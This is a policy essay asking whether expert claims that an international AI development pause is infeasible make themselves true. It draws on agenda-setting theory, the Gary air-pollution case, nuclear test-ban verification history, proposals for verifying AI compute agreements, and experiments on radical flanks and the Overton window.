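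3. In the political stream, elections, changes of administration, campaigns by organised groups and shifts in the national mood alter what politicians are willing to do.

A disaster or an election sometimes opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a period when politicians are receptive and advocates can link a problem to a solution. Because windows close quickly, politicians tend to choose from proposals that are already worked out. Kingdon found that presidents and prominent members of Congress do most to set the agenda, while less visible specialists do most to determine which alternatives politicians choose from.

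The specialists discard most ideas. To survive, an idea has to look technically feasible, meaning that it would do what its advocates want and that somebody has worked out how to administer it. It also has to fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost. They also ask whether the public would accept it and whether elected politicians would be receptive. Advocates may rework an idea that falls short or let it fade.

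A proposal can be called impossible at several points in this screening. A computer scientist's claim that nobody could detect a hidden training run counts against a pause on technical feasibility. So does a China scholar's opinion that Beijing would cheat, because a pause that only one side kept might not achieve its aim. A campaign strategist who says that voters would never accept the cost is making a claim about public consent. The specialists on any one subject are few and tend to know one another, so a remark at a workshop for twenty congressional aides could do more to remove an option than an interview seen by millions.

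This kind of screening can also affect whether a pause would succeed if governments tried one. Suppose an AI accident makes new policy politically possible, and ministers ask what they can do within a month. If specialists gave up on a pause five years earlier, nobody will have drafted rules on which training runs it covers, who enforces it and what would end it. Ministers will probably choose a licensing or reporting scheme that is ready. If they insist on a pause anyway, they will have to improvise one, and it is more likely to fail. A pause is then less likely to be tried and less likely to work, so the specialists' judgment that it was unrealistic has become more accurate than it was when they made it.

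In Kingdon's account, however, most ideas that specialists discard really are unworkable, and a government that considered all of them would get nothing done. Specialists also keep working on some ideas that everybody expects to lose. National health insurance had failed several times in the United States before Kingdon's interviews, but its supporters still had plans ready whenever the subject returned. Kingdon thought that advocates often need years of "softening up" to get the public and other specialists used to an idea. A claim that a proposal is infeasible therefore does harm only if it persuades the advocates or their funders to stop.

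### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to find non-decisions in the real world is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution much later than others. Steven Lukes describes the results in detail in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Differences in pollution levels and in the population did not fully explain the delays, so Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally dirty and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, and Gary did so in 1962.

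When East Chicago acted on air pollution, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, whereas Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. Crenson argued that for a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue because they expected US Steel to oppose it, and that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep it from coming up. An activist recalled that the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then take no position, which left campaigners with nobody to fight. The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Crenson thought the city still wrote its rules with the company in mind.

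Comparing two cities could not separate the effect of the dominant company from that of the strong party, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to make less progress as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, because clean air did not provide the specific favours they traded in. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Cities preoccupied with business development tended to neglect dirty air.

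Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who defended Dahl's way of studying power, objected to this kind of research in general. Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and thought it wrong for outsiders to choose which of them mattered to a community. Wolfinger added that if people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and researchers cannot tell which. On this view, the people of Gary may not have cared much about smoke. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objected instead that Bachrach and Baratz had not separated covert control by somebody from a general bias in the system.

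Lukes replied that somebody may have exercised power even if this is difficult to prove. Claims about power always depend on what people would otherwise have done, and Gary is a favourable case because nearly everyone would prefer not to be poisoned. Crenson also had evidence that similar people did act against pollution in cities without a dominant company. This is a good answer to Wolfinger, but it depends on Lukes's condition that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. Workers in a one-company town might reasonably have doubted that. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (Indiana Historical Bureau, 2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same part of Indiana, who complained in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to mention to a councilman that it could move. His remark suggests that officials were giving way to a threat about jobs that may or may not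 have been real.

Gary's silence resembles what PauseAI fears, since people expected to lose and so did not try. But nobody seems to have told them that clean air was impossible. US Steel's reputation made an attempt look futile, even though neighboring East Chicago had shown thirteen years earlier that a steel city could pass controls. Crenson's study is evidence that expecting defeat can keep an issue from arising, but not that experts' statements produce that expectation.

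### The evidence about AI

Polsby's objection applies less to an AI pause than to clean air in Gary. He was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. The 2023 letter and the surveys that campaigners cite show that many people want a pause, so researchers don't have to infer a hidden grievance. It is harder to show that claims of infeasibility explain how governments responded to the proposal.

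Oldenburg and Papyshev come closest to this question in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares a text from each of three groups that try to influence AI policy. The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, presents technology and free markets as the way to solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by critics of the industry, focuses on present harms and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's view of the future, its social values, its idea of science and how much room it leaves for human choice. They conclude that all three treat the path of AI as largely fixed unless society adopts the group's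 own remedy, and that such stories narrow the range of policies that look viable.

That conclusion is less relevant to infeasibility claims than it first appears, because although all three texts may narrow the debate, none does so by calling restraint impossible. Anyone who says that disaster will come unless governments stop AI assumes that governments can. The third group thinks that not building a system is a respectable choice. Andreessen objects to restraint because he thinks it would be harmful, not because he thinks it could not be done.

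Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Britain's AI Security Institute accepts ever more powerful models as inevitable, even though it studies catastrophic risks. An agency whose founding documents treat more powerful models as a given has little reason to plan for halting them. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), who found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach thought this view could become entrenched, because governments that invest on the strength of such promises then need them to come true. The 2025 White House order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI illustrates a different process, closer to what Crenson found in cities preoccupied with development. When officials define the subject as a race, a restriction looks like an obstacle, and nobody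 needs to argue that it is impossible.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer "pragmatic" governance, in which officials test policies in small pilots and respond to harms they can observe. This approach could also screen out a pause on superintelligence. A pause is meant to prevent a harm that nobody has observed, and a national pilot would not show whether rivals would join. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the objection that some disasters allow no second attempt, and answer that governments should treat such scenarios as hypotheses to debate and test. Under that rule, governments might discuss a pause for a long time without considering it an option.

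Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether stories reach officials through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they recommend interviews to find out. They chose one text per group and did not measure anybody's influence, so a manifesto and a law may be similar only because both reflect a common view. They report no case in which an aide dropped a draft restriction on AI development, or a funder turned one down, because an expert had called it unrealistic.

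There is some testimony that this kind of screening happened among people worried about AI. In a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace wrote that people concerned about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored strategies for actively slowing it down. These specialists were the most likely to have had a pause plan ready when public interest surged a few months later. But Grace was giving her impression of a community, and its members had other reasons to avoid the subject. Some thought slowing down would hand the lead to less careful developers, and others did not want to antagonise companies whose cooperation they needed. Either reason could have kept a pause off the agenda even if everyone had thought it feasible.

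Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect while memories are fresh. Kingdon asked specialists, year after year, which proposals they were taking seriously and why others had faded, and so learned how they screened ideas. A researcher could put the same questions to the officials, legislative staff and grant-makers who worked on AI policy in 2023, and compare the answers with their drafts from that year. If a pause appears in early drafts and disappears after a meeting with technical advisers, the infeasibility claim probably mattered. If it was never in the drafts, it would be more useful to ask whether anybody had thought of it as something a government could do.

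## Why the tools for checking an agreement may never get built

Officials who had never prepared for an AI pause would have to improvise both its rules and its inspections. Verification takes instruments, trained people and years of testing. If governments hear that nobody could police a limit on AI, they have little reason to pay for any of this. The limit then stays unenforceable because the equipment doesn't exist, and the claim that it couldn't be verified appears to have been correct.

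This loop also makes an attempt less likely to succeed. In the earlier invented example, a serious attempt at a pause had a 50 percent chance of working. If that chance drops to 20 percent because governments have no inspection tools when they try, the forecast falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, and the pause really has become less feasible.

The claim that restraint is infeasible can make itself true in this way only if it is the reason the tools go unfunded, and if funding would have produced tools that work. The history of nuclear testing can help check both conditions, because governments argued for years about whether they could detect secret tests and then spent heavily on finding out.

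### The quarrel over underground tests

In the 1950s, fear of radioactive fallout created pressure for a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists could detect explosions in the air or the sea fairly easily. But they could detect a bomb buried deep enough to contain its radioactivity only from seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle whether monitoring was possible before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected a delaying tactic but agreed, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958.

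The experts had seismic records from a single underground test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes widely differing proposals. The Soviet delegation suggested 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps 20 to 100 a year. The conference recommended a system along Penney's lines and called it technically feasible.

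American officials lost much of this confidence within five months. New data from a test series called Hardtack II suggested that the Geneva system would meet its 90 percent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, though by the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a trick known as decoupling, could make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

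*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Barth, describes another round of technical talks in late 1959, at which each scientist's position matched their nationality. Both delegations had the same records, which were poor enough to allow different readings. A one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 on the line the Americans fitted to the records and 4.2 on the Soviet line. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year and the Soviet scientists 3,000 at or above their respective magnitudes. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, and thinks the Americans were genuinely worried about detection.

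### Research that came too late

Respected experts had told politicians that nobody could verify a ban, which resembles the start of the loop, but the US government responded by paying for research. In January 1959 a White House panel led by Lloyd Berkner met to consider how to improve detection. It recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. American support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The Pentagon's research agency took up the recommendations as Project Vela, and Barth estimates that government funding rose more than thirtyfold.

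Vela helped pay for about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Researchers learned that instruments in deep boreholes picked out signals five to ten times more clearly. They also cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. With fewer suspicious events to explain, Washington could ask for fewer inspections on Soviet soil. It wanted 20 a year in 1961. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3.

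In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, unable to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. The nuclear powers then conducted more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network planned in Geneva.

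Negotiations in 1960 show how much the early errors mattered. The United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted that limit a month later, though it still disagreed about inspections and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to mean about 2.5 kilotons at the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing. The limit would have been roughly eight times tighter on the Soviet Union than American experts believed.

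The claim that a ban was unverifiable therefore brought in research money, the opposite of what the loop predicts. It still did harm, because the Cuban missile crisis made both sides more willing to make a deal in 1963, several years before the research had matured. Better seismology at that point would probably have narrowed the dispute over inspections, but it might not have ended the dispute, since Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban.

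The Americans also funded Vela because, with or without a treaty, they wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union was testing. Someone who thought a comprehensive ban was hopeless could still favour the spending.

### A network without a treaty in force

Governments finally agreed on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were operating. They monitor waves in the ground, sea and air and sample for radioactive material. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the five kilotons that Penney hoped for. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009) gives the magnitude of the second test as 4.52, compared with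 4.1 for the first in 2006. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the year's budget at $139.3 million, which covers 325 staff as well as the network.

Yet the treaty is still not in force. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Until all nine ratify, the CTBTO cannot use the treaty's provisions for investigating smaller explosions.

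Latter's theory still comes up in disputes over nuclear testing. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide them, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. A colleague of the official later cited a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size it can identify as a test. In 1959 the worry was that a country could hide a 300-kiloton bomb, whereas the 2026 dispute was about possible tests of a few hundred tonnes. Better detectors have removed most of the technical objection to a ban, but after thirty years of such improvements nine governments still have not ratified one.

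### What inspectors would check in an AI agreement

An agreement to restrain AI would need checks on chips, data centres, training runs and research. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that wants an "off switch" for AI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would regulate training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

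To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips would be easier to track, because few companies make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, at first through constant access to the machines.

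Restrictions on research are harder to police. The draft would prohibit work that leads toward superintelligence or helps people evade the monitoring, and it relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such work. Scher and colleagues think the whole scheme would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that better algorithms could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

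The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a proposal called Plan A in 2026. In this plan the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the governments could trace most of the others through customer records from Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. They would move the chips to licensed "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. The post estimates that the necessary monitoring equipment is one to two years away.

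Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors with access could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Checking what the chips are doing takes more engineering. One approach is to copy the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the equipment would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, though traffic between machines inside the building is harder to cover. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use such records. The operator would commit to a log in advance, and inspectors would re-run random samples of it on isolated machines, so neither country would have to trust the other's chips.

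These estimates deserve some caution, since many come from people who want an agreement. The Geneva experts also extrapolated from very little evidence when they called their system feasible. The next tests seemed to contradict them, but later tests proved them right.

### What early warning is worth

In the game between two rivals, a government had to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. That threshold applies when S, the government's payoff from holding back while its rival races, is 0. Suppose inspectors would spot a secret programme early enough for the government to restart its own and limit its loss, raising S to 2. The loss from trusting a rival that races then falls from 3 to 1, and the threshold falls to 1 / (3 + 1), or 25 percent.

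With verification, the discouraging speech that cut the government's confidence to 0.4 no longer makes it race, because it now expects 5.2 from holding back and 4.6 from racing. Verification therefore weakens the effect of claims that rivals won't hold back, which is one more reason a claim that discourages verification can do lasting harm.

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it, and that time may shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader already knows. This learning at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, but it runs out as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up.

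Now suppose both countries pause, so the gap in capability stays the same. They go on installing computing power, which in Gan's example doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the research speed available to a cheat doubles every year. A simplified version of the model gives the catch-up time as

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the start. For a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. After a year of pausing, the follower's own research could run twice as fast, so u halves and the catch-up time falls to about 8.2 months. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6.

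| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Detections per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a second part of the model. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Because a country gets more by cheating than by pausing, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race. If the other side catches a cheat in time, an open race follows and the cheat gets 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the same as a country gets when both pause. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to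 reach 32 percent.

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each of them more than it gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. A two-month delay in restarting after an alarm would end the agreement in month 10.9 instead of 18.9, while a verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5.

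These results indicate how much the loop could matter. Engineers can lower the cost of monitoring before any pause begins, and in Gan's example halving that cost would add more than a year to the agreement. Halving it matters even more when countries are close to equal. A follower six months behind the leader, with the same computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement that is impossible at the assumed cost would become possible at half of it.

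Gan stresses that the dates follow from chosen inputs and do not predict how long a treaty would last. The model treats a rival's overtaking the leader during the pause as decisive, though in its main scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still wins. A 32 percent chance of detection deters a calculating rival, but a rival who cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which few governments would find reassuring. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome even with good monitoring.

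The time limit exists because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped computing power would extend or remove it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a related criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the chips that would accumulate under Plan A "dry tinder" because they could be used for a burst of AI research if the agreement broke down. As one remedy, the paper suggests limiting AI mainly by limiting computing power, which would also be easier to enforce.

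### Hidden chips and scarce trust

Evidence suggests that large numbers of chips can already go untracked. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and would be enough for some 40,000 clusters of the smallest size that requires monitoring under the draft agreement. Public records cannot replace inspectors, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that a dataset built from them covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

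The smuggling figures are weaker evidence against an agreement than they seem. Those chips went to a country whose government had no reason to help the Americans find them, whereas under an agreement both governments would have promised to open their records. The largest training clusters, with more than 100,000 chips, use as much power as a medium-sized city and would be hard to hide, so a secret project would probably have to be much smaller and slower. But a government that decided to cheat would have no reason to help either, and better algorithms would gradually let a small hidden cluster do what once took a large one.

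Lack of trust may be a bigger obstacle than lack of tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists obstacles including a trade-off between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening. Khrushchev's fear of espionage reflected the same trade-off, and inspectors in an AI data centre could see far more valuable secrets than inspectors at the site of a suspected explosion. Gan's model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so it omits the risk of exposing secrets. The institutions are also weak. Ahead of planned talks between the United States and China, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that Beijing had no clearly empowered body for assessing the risks of frontier AI, and that the American process was voluntary, contested and incomplete.

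This is a strong objection to the idea that tools alone would bring about a pause, but a weaker one to building them, because tools can reduce how much trust an agreement needs. As seismology improved, the Americans needed fewer inspections, and the 1963 treaty included none because each side could watch for banned tests from outside the other's territory. For AI, satellites may show a data centre's size and power supply, but they can't show what it is computing. The systems that Cankaya and others are designing would partly fill that gap, though only with the host government's permission.

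### Who is paying

Nobody seems to have published a total for spending on AI verification, and the visible work is small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. Philanthropic grants may also fund some work, since *Introducing Plan A* mentions recommendations for grants to groups developing the equipment. For comparison, the $18 million a year that Berkner's panel wanted for seismology in 1959 would be close to $200 million today.

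*Fides*, an open-source project, is building software for checking an agreement. Its approach requires 17 lines of engineering work, and its summary of a status report by Amodo lists most of them as not started or not on track.

Demand for these tools has grown, though. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Anthropic has promised to help build such systems. Amodo cites Project Vela as a model.

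It is hard to tell whether claims of infeasibility have held this work back. Amodo dates the field to 2020, so some people were funding it long before a pause became a prominent proposal. The field may be small simply because the tools have few customers, since no agreement yet requires them. A government might also hesitate because it doesn't want its own data centres inspected.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary. They argue that people who doubt the danger should still want the option. This resembles the second motive for Vela, which didn't depend on believing in a treaty. Enforcing export controls could supply a similar motive now, since a government that wants to stop smuggling needs to know where chips are, whatever it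 thinks of a pause. It would have less reason to pay for tools that show what a foreign data centre is computing, because those need the foreign government's cooperation and therefore some prospect of an agreement.

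## The Overton window and what experiments show about it

Governments will probably not pay for inspection tools, or draft rules for a pause in AI development, if politicians expect voters to punish them for it. Commentators often use the term "Overton window" for the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without losing office over it. Sceptics say that a pause lies far outside the window, and campaigners say they are moving the window. If politicians learn where the window is partly from what experts tell them, experts who call a pause politically impossible could help to make it so.

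Many people also use "Overton window" for a tactic of demanding something extreme so that a milder demand looks reasonable. Whether the tactic works affects how much harm an infeasibility claim can do. If a hopeless campaign to ban superintelligence makes it easier to pass a licensing law, then persuading the campaigners to give up also makes the licensing law less likely to pass. If the campaign gives all AI regulation a bad name, persuading them to give up may help.

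### What Overton meant

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), Overton wanted to explain to potential donors in the mid-1990s how an organisation that doesn't take part in elections or vote on bills can still influence policy. Michigan Capitol Confidential, the centre's news site, describes Overton's model as a legal pad numbered from 0 to 100, with a sliding plastic window that showed only the numbers from 30 to 60. If the numbers were tax rates and you wanted a rate of 20 percent, you had to move the window. Overton called it the "window of political possibilities". After Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, colleagues renamed it the Overton window.

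Russell (2006), the centre's first essay on the idea for general readers, compares the policies on any issue to an upright yardstick, with the extremes at either end and only one stretch politically possible at a time. Lehman (2010) explains in *The Overton Window* that Overton arranged policies vertically, from less freedom to more, to avoid comparison with the left and right of party politics. A policy is inside the window if officeholders believe they can support it and still win the next election.

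Lehman, the centre's president, also says that politicians rarely move the window. They mostly react to what the public already accepts, so policy change follows political change, which follows social change. Ideas, events and social movements move the window, which can also widen or narrow. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, politicians there could not seriously propose charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. By 2006 these schools were well established. That year the commentator Joshua Treviño added a scale of acceptability that runs from unthinkable through radical, acceptable, sensible and popular to policy. Mises Wire defines a radical idea as one that activists debate outside the mainstream.

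Russell claims that only policies inside the window will succeed, however hard a group campaigns. Nobody can test this if the only evidence of where the window lies is which policies succeed. Lehman's definition is more useful, because a researcher could ask politicians which policies they think they could support without losing office. It also allows that they can sometimes pass a policy that costs them their seats. In 2010 Lehman wondered whether supporters of President Obama's health care law would suffer "Overton's Revenge" at the coming elections. The Democrats lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives that November, partly because of a weak economy, but the law survived.

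Lehman's definition depends on both what voters think of a policy and what politicians think voters will do about it. An expert who calls an AI pause politically infeasible can narrow the window without changing any voter's opinion of a pause, because legislators who believe the expert will be less likely to think they can support one.

### The popular version

Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, an essay from a newsletter on American politics, describes the popular version of the idea as a "mutant" of the original. In this version, people promote an extreme policy to make a more moderate one look reasonable, which the essay compares to a cinema selling an absurdly large soda to make the medium one look sensible. Beautiful Trouble, a guide for activists, advises people who want a public health insurance option to promote campaigners for single-payer care, in which the government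 insures everyone. In Overton's original version, advocates argue for a policy because they want it and hope to persuade people, whereas in the popular version it doesn't matter whether the extreme policy makes sense.

The essay accepts that framing can work. Joe Biden's 2020 health plan looked moderate partly because Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer care in 2016. It argues that this helped because single-payer care is a reasonable idea that other countries already use. It says the slogan "abolish the police", by contrast, did not make milder police reforms look moderate and made Democratic leaders want to avoid the whole subject.

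In *tlevin's shortform*, the forum writer tlevin similarly argues that an AI policy proposal from outside the Overton window can narrow it. tlevin asks for studies of this effect, since anybody can pick historical cases to suit either side.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

The closest tests come from research on protest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a more moderate one. The first group's goals and tactics varied, while the moderate group's description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged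 oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

Reading about the violent tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The other experiment, on animal rights, produced a gain of the same size. The effect is small, so about 54 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who read about the stone-throwing would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who read about the marches. Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast with the violence, which made the moderate group's methods look milder and led participants to identify with the group more.

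Radical goals had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. That is a problem for the popular version of the Overton window, which is mostly about goals. Campaigners for an AI pause generally march, sign letters and lobby, so any contrast with moderates has to come from their demands. Radical goals also greatly reduced support for the group that held them. Wanting to end all use of animal products lowered it by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for violent tactics.

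However, the public may not regard an AI pause as radical in this sense. Few Americans want to give up meat and leather, but the surveys that PauseAI cites show large majorities for a pause. Claiming that a pause is infeasible might therefore do some of the damage, by leading people to see a fairly popular demand as fringe.

Voters may also react differently when they compare policies rather than organisations. In six survey experiments on American politics, adding an extreme proposal to a debate made the mainstream proposal on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it, as the popular version predicts. But those surveys measured reactions to short descriptions of policies, and in real debates opponents also use an extreme proposal to discredit similar ones. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments, where nobody tried to persuade participants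 that the two groups were the same. Participants also read about the groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely.

In November 2022, the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after suggested that greater awareness of the group increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found less consistent effects in *The Radical Flank*, where participants read invented newspaper articles about protests. In their British experiment, with 485 participants, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In their American experiment, with 455, it lowered support for the radicals but did not raise support for the moderates.

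Such tactics can also hurt a movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff published as *The Activist's Dilemma*, reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Feinberg and Willer also helped to find the benefit to moderate groups. Both effects can occur together, since a moderate group can gain from the contrast with its violent allies while the movement as a whole loses sympathy. But Simpson and colleagues looked for harm to the wider cause and found none. In their animal rights experiment, violent tactics did not change participants' views on broader questions, such as whether they would eat less meat, so the moderate group gained supporters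 but its cause did not. Someone who hopes that a campaign to ban superintelligence will help pass a licensing law needs the campaign to increase support for the law, and not only for the moderate groups that back it.

### Asking for too much first

A large demand might also help a smaller one through bargaining. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues had assistants ask 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 17 percent agreed. When students had first refused to volunteer regularly for two years at a juvenile detention centre, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip. When the assistant described both favours and let the student choose, 25 percent picked the trip. Each condition had 24 students, so the gap between 17 and 25 percent is only two students,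 and hearing about the bigger favour did little unless the student had also refused it.

Cialdini and colleagues explained the result by reciprocity. The assistant seems to make a concession by asking for less, and the student feels obliged to make one in return. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, Oliver Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a replication 45 years later. Assistants put the same questions to 410 people at the University of Cologne, and the pattern was almost identical. This is reassuring because many famous results in the field have failed to replicate, but FORRT's replication register entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists no other replication.

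The technique transfers poorly to politics. In a second experiment, Cialdini and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. The people who want to ban superintelligence are mostly not the people who ask for licensing or audits, so a legislator who turns down the ban is under no obligation to the others. Legislators also have to defend their votes in public and negotiate with people who remember earlier demands.

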